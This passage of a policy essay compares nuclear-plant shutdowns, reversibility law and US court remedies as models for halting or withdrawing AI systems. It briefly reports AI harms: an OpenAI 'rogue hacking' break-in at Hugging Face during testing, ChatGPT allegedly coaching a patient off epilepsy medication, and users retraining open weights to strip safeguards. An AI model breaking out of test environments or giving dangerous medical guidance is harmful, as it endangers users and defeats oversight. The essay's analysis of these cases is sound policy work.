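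### Peach Bottom, closed over sleeping operators

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping in the control room. A week later, after initial checks, it ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours (NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The other reactor was already off for refuelling. Operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*). An NRC official testified that on one occasion a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were asleep at once (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*).

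The NRC acted although there had been no accident. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it explained that it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. It blamed managers as well as operators, because the managers had failed to identify and correct the problem.

As with Cruise's driverless cars, the NRC could act on what people had done without estimating how likely a disaster was. It let Peach Bottom reopen in April 1989, two years after ordering it to shut down, and the plant then had to complete a checklist of technical items before it reached full power (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). The NRC also proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each.

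The agency has not always been so strict. A critic of the NRC notes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that the agency, for no apparent reason, responded much more mildly to sleeping staff in 2007.

### Davis-Besse and the order that the NRC never issued

At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, the evidence was harder to get because it was on top of the reactor, where nobody could inspect it properly while the plant was running. In 2001 another plant found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down to refuel.

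On 21 November 2001, the NRC's executive director, Travers, told the commissioners that staff intended to issue an immediately effective order (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*). Eight days later, the head of reactor regulation instead accepted a shutdown on 16 February, provided that FirstEnergy took extra precautions.

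On 7 March, with the plant shut, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the cooling water, and it had started to bulge. If both the lining and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the congressional audit office, GAO. The plant stayed shut for two years.

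The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the delay was largely meant to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that staff had come to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before closing a plant. The commissioners rejected both findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the agency's experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern in letting the plant run for the extra weeks. He said the cracks were within the range the experts had predicted and that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion.

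Meserve's reply is fair about the cracks, but the risk estimate was poor even leaving the corrosion aside. GAO's consultants found that staff had not analysed the estimate's uncertainty, which was probably large enough to make its usefulness doubtful. GAO concluded that the estimate was too low, yet even that estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts.

The Inspector General's findings also suggest that the burden of proof moved from the plant owners to the NRC. The NRC had asked owners to justify running past 31 December, but its staff then had to explain why that date was any safer than 1 January. They couldn't, because one more day adds very little risk. FirstEnergy could have used the same argument against any deadline. It would have made more sense to compare the risk over all 47 extra days with the cost of an unplanned shutdown.

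A known leak would have violated the plant's operating rules, but staff could not confirm one without the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone. They could instead have ordered a shutdown for lack of reasonable assurance, as at Peach Bottom, and Meserve insisted that they would have done so if the company had not justified the delay. But the NRC had no written guidance on when to shut a plant, so staff used guidance meant for licence amendments. GAO recommended writing guidance on shutdowns, but the NRC disagreed.

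### Germany's three-month pause

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Germany's federal government and the leaders of the states concerned agreed to close the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. On 16 March the federal environment ministry asked the states to order the closures, arguing that the reactors' age and the events in Japan raised a suspicion of danger. Two days later the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to close its two reactors at Biblis.

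RWE sued in April. Hesse's administrative court ruled in February 2013 that the order was unlawful, and the Federal Administrative Court rejected the state's appeal that December, according to Gärditz's *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reports that the court considered Hesse's failure to consult RWE before closing the plant "a substantial procedural error".

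Lang and Lang (2016), in *EnBW*, report that a court in Bonn saw other faults in a nearly identical order to EnBW, another operator. The court thought the state of Baden-Württemberg had simply carried out a decision made by others, when the law required it to use its own discretion. It also thought that a general reassessment of risk after Fukushima, together with the age of the plants, did not show a specific possibility of damage. Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute, had concluded soon after the orders that a mere suspicion of danger was not enough.

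Hesse could easily have fixed the missing hearing by giving RWE two or three days to respond, since there is no sign that Biblis was more dangerous that week than the week before. The lack of specific evidence was a more serious problem, because following the procedure more carefully would not have fixed it.

RWE, E.ON and EnBW together claimed about €875 million for the pause, according to Clean Energy Wire. In 2016 courts rejected EnBW's €261 million claim and E.ON's €382 million claim because neither company had challenged the orders at the time. In Germany a company generally cannot accept an unlawful order and claim damages from the state later. According to the Bonn court, a lawsuit would have suspended the order, so EnBW could have kept its reactors running. DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016) reported E.ON's reply that its plants would have been offline long enough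 to lose a similar amount anyway.

RWE had the strongest claim, for €235 million, because it had sued at once. But the operators later announced that they would drop their lawsuits over the pause, along with others about nuclear waste, according to the Social Democratic politicians Vogt and Heil in *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an*. So the companies appear to have received no damages for the pause.

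The German rule encourages companies to go to court early, before losses build up. It also weakens emergency orders, because a company can suspend one by suing, which it cannot do under the NRC's rule. And it disadvantages a company that complies to stay on good terms with the government. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have lost any claim to damages by obeying the Commerce Department's letter and negotiating instead of suing.

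### What Germany paid for

The €2.4 billion was compensation for a law that parliament passed in the summer of 2011. The law closed the oldest reactors permanently and set final dates for the rest, ending in 2022. A 2002 law had limited how much more electricity each plant could produce. In late 2010 parliament raised these limits by an average of about 12 years' worth of production per plant, and the 2011 law reversed the increase.

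On 6 December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law. It held that the state had not expropriated the companies, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired their property, and that parliament could cancel the extra electricity allowances granted in 2010. But the state had to make up for two kinds of loss, according to the court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). First, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall could no longer use up the electricity allowances they received in 2002 in their own plants before the closing dates. Second, some operators had invested in their plants during the few months when the 2010 extension was in force, and parliament had given them good reason to rely on it.

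The Court accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in Germany. Parliament could still close the plants, because when it judges a high-risk technology it may give weight to events that change only the public's awareness of the risk. The ministries had similarly little evidence to support the pause, but the power they used depended on signs of danger.

Parliament missed the Court's June 2018 deadline for fixing the law, and the Court intervened again in 2020. The government signed a settlement with the four companies on 25 March 2021, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes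 with plant operators*.

Germany's environment ministry calculated most of RWE's share by multiplying 25.9 million megawatt-hours of unused electricity by €33.22 per megawatt-hour, which gives €860 million. The other €20 million was presumably for wasted investments.

| | The pause of March 2011 | The phase-out law of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | State ministries, at the federal government's request | The federal parliament |
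| Court ruling | Unlawful at Biblis, because Hesse had not heard RWE | Mostly constitutional, but the state owed compensation |
| Sum | Claims of about €875 million | Settlement of about €2.428 billion |
| What the companies received | Apparently nothing | The full settlement |

### Takahama, stopped by a court

In Japan, a court stopped two reactors that the regulator had approved. The Takahama plant stands less than 30 kilometres from parts of neighbouring Shiga prefecture, and in January 2015 a group of 29 people living in Shiga asked the Otsu District Court to halt its reactors 3 and 4. The court granted an injunction on 9 March 2016, less than six weeks after reactor 3 had resumed operation. The judge found that nobody could guarantee the reactors' safety, even though the regulator had concluded that they met its revised post-Fukushima standards, according to World Nuclear News' *Injunction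 remains on operation of Takahama reactors*.

The Osaka High Court lifted the injunction on 28 March 2017. It deferred to the regulator's standards and praised them for using up-to-date science, according to Japan Press Weekly's *High court reverses lower court ruling and gives go-ahead to Takahama NPP* (2017). Greenpeace's *Japanese court caves to nuclear industry* (2017) describes the ruling as a surrender to the operator, Kansai Electric Power. It also mentions an injunction that the Fukui District Court issued against the same reactors in 2015, which was no longer in force by the time of the Otsu ruling.

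Kansai expected to save about $63 million a month with both reactors running, according to Enerdata. At that rate, the injunction cost it nearly $800 million. This is a rough figure because reactor 4 had already shut down automatically after an electrical fault.

Letting residents go to court gives the public some protection against a regulator that is too close to the industry, which Davis-Besse suggests is a real danger. But a judge with no engineering training may overrule specialists, and it can take a year to find out whether a higher court agrees. The same would apply to AI, where judges would have even fewer settled standards to rely on.

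### How far AI resembles a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant is a large building at a known address, and once its reactor is off, nobody can run a copy of it elsewhere. Nobody can run a copy of a hosted model after it is shut down either, unless someone has stolen the weights, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

The NRC also has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, whereas the United States has no inspection programme for training runs. Inspectors inside AI companies would help, but they would need to be able to recognise warning signs. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had information about acid deposits on the reactor lid and air monitors clogged with the same material, but they did not fully pass it on because they did not realise it could indicate a serious problem. AI inspectors would have a harder job, because nobody yet has long experience of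 which oddities in a model's behaviour come before an accident.

Officials could deal more easily with a case like Peach Bottom. Anyone can recognise a sleeping operator, and if a developer's staff ignored alerts from their monitoring software for five months, the company's records would probably show it. But Peach Bottom's owner held a licence that depended on running the plant safely. US developers of frontier models have no such licence, so Congress would have to impose a duty on them before an official could suspend a model for breaching it.

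Compensation would also be harder to calculate, even if US law on the taking of property allowed a claim. Electricity has a market price, and RWE could have used its allowance years later if parliament had let its plants run. A frontier model loses much of its commercial value when a rival releases a better one. If officials wrongly kept a model offline for a year, the developer would claim a year of lost sales, and the government could reply that customers would have left after three months anyway.

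## Reversibility as a legal principle

No general rule in the United States, the EU or international law limits companies to introducing new technology in ways that somebody can later undo. A cautious legislator might want one, because officials can let a nuclear plant restart if they closed it by mistake but cannot take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Narrower rules exist for the environment, genetically modified organisms and nuclear waste, and some of them only require officials to consider irreversible effects before going ahead.

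### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". He recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

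Because Collingridge put little hope in better forecasts, he recommended that decision-makers prefer options they can correct quickly and cheaply if those options turn out to be wrong.

### Precaution

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Governments adopted the declaration in 1992, but it is not a binding treaty, and Principle 15 does not require anyone to make a technology reversible.

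EU courts enforce a version of precaution. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld it in 2002.

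Denmark had raised the alarm, but the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health there and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court held that the Council could depart from this advice if it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The Council did not have to prove that the danger was real, but it needed as thorough a scientific assessment as possible and could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. It also could not aim for "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

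Irreversibility helped the Council's case. The court called antibiotic resistance "virtually irreversible", whereas the Council had described its ban as an interim measure that it might reconsider after more research. Danish doctors did not yet use this class of antibiotics, so the ban there mainly protected a treatment they might need later. The European Commission could cite the ruling if a provider contested a request to recall an AI model, but it would still need test results or equally solid evidence.

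### Review before commitment

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency planning a major action that would significantly affect the environment must describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the Act forbids only uninformed decisions, so the agency may then go ahead even if the action is unwise.

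Courts have been stricter about when the review takes place. In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the government had issued oil and gas leases in national forests, and some of the leases did not let it forbid drilling later. A federal appeals court held that the government had to either finish its environmental study before issuing those leases or keep the power to prevent any disturbance of the land.

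An AI law could use the same test and require a full review at the last moment when officials can still stop a release, which for open weights is just before publication. The 1969 Act would not achieve this, because it covers decisions by federal agencies, and a company can publish its weights without any agency decision.

### Step-by-step release of modified organisms

Living things reproduce and cross borders, so the EU is stricter about genetically modified organisms. Directive 2001/18 adopts a "step by step" principle: a developer may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if earlier results indicate that this is safe. Consent to sell an organism lasts at most ten years. The company must then apply for renewal, though it can keep selling while officials decide.

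When consent to sell a genetically modified crop expires, sales end, but any seed or pollen that has spread remains. In 2000, US food companies recalled some 300 products because they might contain StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Grain handlers were still testing for it years later.

Releasing an organism in steps keeps early mistakes small, and so does giving an AI model to a few users first. The EU directive also requires an evaluation of each step before the next, but no official published one before the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

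### France's nuclear waste

France has the most explicit reversibility rule. It plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste deep underground at a site called Cigéo. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), this waste makes up 3% of the country's radioactive waste by volume but more than 99% of its radioactivity, and some of it can stay dangerous for several hundred thousand years. A 2006 law required any such site to remain reversible for at least 100 years. The government justified this requirement with the precautionary principle.

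A 2016 law defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the site or to reconsider earlier choices. The operator must start with a pilot phase in which every container stays easy to retrieve and staff practise retrieving some. Parliament must vote again before full operation, and only a new law can authorise final closure.

Environmental groups objected that the law guaranteed nothing after 100 years, although damage to groundwater might be permanent. France's Constitutional Council rejected their challenge in *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), but it also derived a new duty from the environmental charter in the country's constitution. When parliament adopts measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, it must ensure that present choices do not compromise the ability of future generations and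 other peoples to meet their own needs. It must also preserve their freedom of choice.

This is probably the closest any of these legal systems comes to a constitutional principle of reversibility. But it applies only to the environment, and the Council said it would not question parliament's method unless current science showed it to be "manifestly inappropriate". Judges may also lack objective criteria for deciding whether a site is reversible, according to a 2026 paper from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has nonetheless ruled that Cigéo meets the requirement.

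The French rule also allows the site to eventually become irreversible. An open site needs people to look after it, and parliament did not want to leave the whole burden of the waste to later generations. The rule therefore postpones the irreversible step and requires a public decision first.

Legislators could usefully copy the practice retrievals in AI law. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show in a drill that it can switch the model off everywhere, and that hospitals and other essential users have a substitute.

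### The duty to assess a moratorium

In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a framework convention that is the first binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 16(4), each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

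A government could carry out this assessment and ban nothing. It also decides for itself which uses are incompatible. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

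The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists reversibility among the factors that governments should consider when they assess risks. The report also recommends that any moratorium come with a review procedure, so that a government can lift it once the risk has fallen far enough.

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The United States, the United Kingdom and 18 other countries have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It was still not in force in late September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Until it takes effect, signatories have to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, but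 they do not have to assess the need for a moratorium.

### What the power to withdraw is worth

Economists have a way to value reversibility. Two papers from 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry, studied projects that nobody can undo, such as developing a wild area. Both found that comparing average outcomes makes such projects look better than they are, because it ignores what people could learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for what this comparison omits, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This value exists even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

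Take an AI system that could be in use for two periods. If it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, it yields 10 in each period. If it is unsafe, it loses 30 in each. Everyone learns the truth after the first period, whether or not anyone has used the system. The average value of one period's use is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

A permanent release is worth 2 in each period, or 4 in total. If the developer waits, it gets nothing in the first period and releases the system in the second only if the system is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A release that officials can undo is worth 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, or 10 in total. The power to withdraw is worth 6 because there is a 20% chance that it prevents a second loss of 30.

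Someone who ignored learning would value waiting at 2, the average for one period's use, and would choose the permanent release at 4. With learning included, waiting is worth 8. The difference of 6 between the two values of waiting is the quasi-option value. The p × L > C rule for halts omits this value, so it sets the threshold for stopping an irreversible release too high.

The ranking changes if the possible loss in the first period is much larger, as in the last column of the table, where it is 100 instead of 30.

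| Choice | First period | Second period | Total | Total if the first loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent release | 2 | 2 | 4 | −10 |
| Wait, then release if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Release with a power to withdraw | 2 | 8 | 10 | −4 |

Waiting is best once the first-period loss exceeds 40. The power to withdraw is still worth 6, but withdrawal comes too late to prevent the first loss. It works well against harm that builds up gradually, such as bad medical advice, and poorly against a single attack on a power grid.

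### Taking back an AI release

Hosted access comes closest to the reversible release in the example. The provider can switch the model off within minutes, but users keep any answers they already have, including working attack code.

Nobody can withdraw open weights after release, because they are a file that anyone can copy. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to download at one gigabit a second. The copy runs without contacting the developer, who cannot install a repair. The developer can end the licence, which may make further use unlawful but does not stop the software.

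Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards and publish the result. A website that searches for the original file by its digital fingerprint may miss the altered one, because even a small change to the weights changes the fingerprint.

Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to some websites, but copies kept circulating. Theft of a hosted model's weights could cause the same problem. If f is the chance that a withdrawal fails because a copy has escaped, the reversible release in the example is worth 10 − 6f, and waiting is better once f exceeds 1/3. A release by a provider with poor security is therefore much less reversible than the provider's ability to shut down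 the model would suggest.

Distillation has a similar effect. Withdrawing a model stops rivals from querying it, but they keep any successor they have already trained on its answers. An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover such successors, though US officials would first have to identify them and could do little about a developer in China.

Staged access reduces the first loss. Suppose a tenth of the users get the system in the first period, and gains and losses shrink in proportion. With the possible loss of 100, the first period is worth −1.2 instead of −12, and the total is 6.8. Waiting is still worth 8, but only because the example assumes that people learn the truth without using the system. If they could learn it only from use, waiting would be worth at most 2. Losses also may not shrink in proportion, because one skilled attacker could do all the damage, so it matters who gets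 access first.

A developer can also host a model for a while and then publish the weights. In the example this is worth 10, as much as a release that stays reversible, because by then everyone knows whether the system is safe. Real hosted use is less informative, since it does not show what people would do with the model after removing its safeguards.

Users' dependence can make even a hosted model hard to withdraw. In June 2026, businesses lost a model they had built into their products, and such losses grow as more businesses rely on one service. If withdrawing an unsafe system causes a loss of K, the reversible release is worth 10 − 0.2K, so waiting is better once K exceeds 10. When K reaches 30, withdrawal does as much harm as it prevents, and the power to withdraw is worth nothing even though officials still hold it. Collingridge described this problem. Requiring essential users to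 keep a substitute would reduce it.

### When holding back is also irreversible

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), gives two reasons to take special care over irreversible harm. The first is quasi-option value, which justifies paying a limited premium to keep a choice open. In the example, the power to withdraw adds 6 to the value of a permanent release, but waiting is already worth 8, so the power is worth buying only at a price below 2. The second reason is that money cannot replace some losses, such as the extinction of a species. This reason would apply even if nobody expected to learn more.

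Sunstein also recognizes that people can easily stretch the idea of irreversibility. Every choice is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody gets the time back. Precautions can be irreversible too. If a country spends heavily on cutting emissions and cheaper methods arrive later, it cannot recover the money.

Delaying AI can also cause permanent losses. If a model would have helped researchers find a cure, patients who die during the delay lose that chance for good. A country may find it hard to return to a technology it has given up. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, and reopening them becomes less realistic as dismantling proceeds. Suppose that in the example, waiting has a probability r of losing the opportunity altogether, perhaps to a foreign rival. Waiting is then worth 8 × (1 − r), and a permanent release is better if r is above one half.

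Users can benefit from the fact that nobody can recall open weights. A hospital with its own copy of a model, for example, can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders the service closed.

Delaying a model and releasing it openly can both have irreversible effects, but a government can end the delay whenever it likes, while nobody can undo the release. That favours a short wait when tests under way are likely to settle whether the model is safe. If no one is doing the tests, waiting produces no new information and so has no quasi-option value, and the people who would have benefited from the model go without it needlessly.

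## Remedies after harm has occurred

At least ten US states sued OpenAI in 2026, although none of them has the power to block an AI model. They relied on general laws about consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance. These laws apply to almost any company, but courts usually act only after someone has been harmed. They can then forbid the conduct, order the company to destroy a model, or award damages.

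### When a judge will order a halt

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute, the US Supreme Court held that a claimant who wins its case does not automatically get a permanent injunction. It must show four things:

1. it has suffered irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later cannot make good;
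2. damages would not be an adequate remedy;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
4. an order would not be against the public interest.

A claimant who cannot wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the claimant must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order. In that case, environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court said this standard was too lenient and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm anyway.

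An injunction against a catastrophe is hard to get because the harm must be "likely". In the earlier example, a halt was worth three times its cost when the chance of disaster was 3%, but a federal judge could hardly call a 3% chance likely. A claimant could point to smaller harms instead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so it is easy to argue that another break-in is likely. But most of these incidents did limited damage, so it is hard to argue that the company should stop training altogether.

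*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) is another obstacle to a broad halt. The US agriculture department had allowed farmers to plant a genetically modified alfalfa without first completing a full environmental study. A federal judge set that decision aside, banned nearly all new planting, and forbade the department to allow even limited planting until it finished the study. The Supreme Court held that the judge had gone too far. Setting the decision aside might have been enough, and the claimants could challenge any limited planting the department later allowed.

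On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion for a broad temporary injunction against OpenAI in a state court in Highlands County, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The injunction would stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". He also wants the court to keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida and to stop OpenAI from advertising it as safe, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. No ruling on the motion appears to have become public by early December.

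State courts have their own tests for injunctions, but Florida's resembles the federal one. The request about development looks weak on scope. No law specifies who the third party would be or what it should test, so the judge would in effect have to set up a licensing office. A ban on internet access during hacking tests would address the break-ins more directly and burden OpenAI far less. California's lawsuit is closer to this, since it asks for better monitoring and secure test environments (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

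### What the FTC can get from a court

The FTC can go to federal court when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking consumer protection law or is about to. When the agency seeks a preliminary injunction, the judge weighs its chance of success against the hardship to the company. Courts have generally not required the FTC to prove irreparable harm, as a private claimant usually must.

The FTC can act quickly against ordinary fraud. On 5 November 2026 it obtained a temporary restraining order against a debt collector that had allegedly taken more than $20 million from people who often owed nothing. The court froze the company's assets and placed it in receivership (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Blog Updates*, 2026).

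Getting money back is harder. For decades the FTC also obtained refunds through its power to seek injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this power covers only orders about future conduct. A lower court in that case had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still seek refunds if a company breaks a specific consumer protection rule. Otherwise it must win a case before its own administrative judge and then show a court that the conduct was plainly dishonest or fraudulent.

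Because no FTC rule sets safety standards for frontier models, the agency would struggle to recover money for people affected by an earlier failure, though it could get an order requiring the developer to secure its tests. States have more options. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California seeks any profits the company made from the challenged practices, and such claims do not depend on the statute at issue in *AMG*.

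### Deleting the model

A company that builds a model from unlawfully collected data still profits from the data if it deletes only the original files. Since 2019 the FTC has therefore required several companies to destroy both the data and what they built from it.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | The photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | The photos, the face data, and the models it had developed with them |
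| WW and Kurbo (2022) | A weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it; WW also paid $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Face recognition in its shops wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters | The images and any models derived from them; it also had to tell outside firms to delete theirs |
| Gravy Analytics (2025) | The data broker sold people's location history without making sure they had consented | The location history and any data products built from it |

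All four companies settled, so no court has decided whether the FTC could obtain deletion in a contested case. *AMG* probably does not rule it out, because deletion is not a payment. However, the four companies' products were specialised tools, mostly built on the disputed data. A judge might well find it disproportionate to destroy a frontier model because one thousandth of its training data was unlawful.

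Copyright owners have a similar remedy. A US court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the items used to make them. The New York Times asked for this in 2023, when it sued OpenAI over models trained on its articles. Success depends partly on whether model weights count as a copy of the works. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model did not contain copies of Getty Images' photographs. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts could get the models to reproduce them.

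The largest settlement so far did not require Anthropic, the defendant, to delete any model. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated books, and to destroy the pirated files.

Even a broad deletion order binds only the company it names and those acting with it. Like a withdrawal, it does not reach downloaded copies or models that rivals have distilled. The company's own later models also pose a problem, because developers use older models to write and grade training material for newer ones. An order that defined "derived" models broadly could cover everything the company made afterwards, while a narrow definition would let the company keep most of what it gained.

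A milder option is to remove the unlawful data's influence and keep the rest of the model. Retraining the model without that data is certain to work, but it costs nearly as much as the original training. Developers would rather use "unlearning", which adjusts the existing weights until the model no longer reproduces the material. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left about 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. Storing the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding largely undid it.

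If an inspector questions a model a thousand times and finds no trace of the data, that is only weak evidence that the data is gone. Checking that a company has destroyed a whole model is easier, though the inspector still has to trust that no other copy exists.

Deletion, like Europe's privacy orders, has little to do with a model's capabilities. This remedy would not require a developer to delete a dangerous model trained on lawful data.

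### Damages from chatbot makers

Someone who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that this caused their injury. In a product liability claim, they must instead show that the product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, and that this defect caused the harm. Causation is difficult to prove in either type of claim when a chatbot's user made the final decision.

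In October 2024, in the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

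In January 2026, before a jury had heard the case, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle it. The court closed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or return, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the companies also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but the terms were not immediately available. The families avoided years of litigation, but other claimants were left with one preliminary ruling that does not bind other judges.

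OpenAI is contesting the same point in a federal court in Florida, which it has asked to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In a related filing, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument may weaken if the chats turn out to contain clear signs of his plans.

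In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned how she could come off her medication in about 25 days and that this led to her death. To show that a safer design was feasible, they point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has lower priority. The parents argue that if OpenAI could build a firm limit for song lyrics, it could have built one for prescriptions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that OpenAI had not yet answered in court and has since discontinued the model.

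States can claim on behalf of many people at once. Eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion. It based the figure on the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). Access alone does not show that a child was harmed, and a court will probably want much better evidence of the state's own losses.

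### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, so claimants in Europe will not have to prove that it is one. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Models on sale before then probably stay under the 1985 directive until their providers change them substantially.

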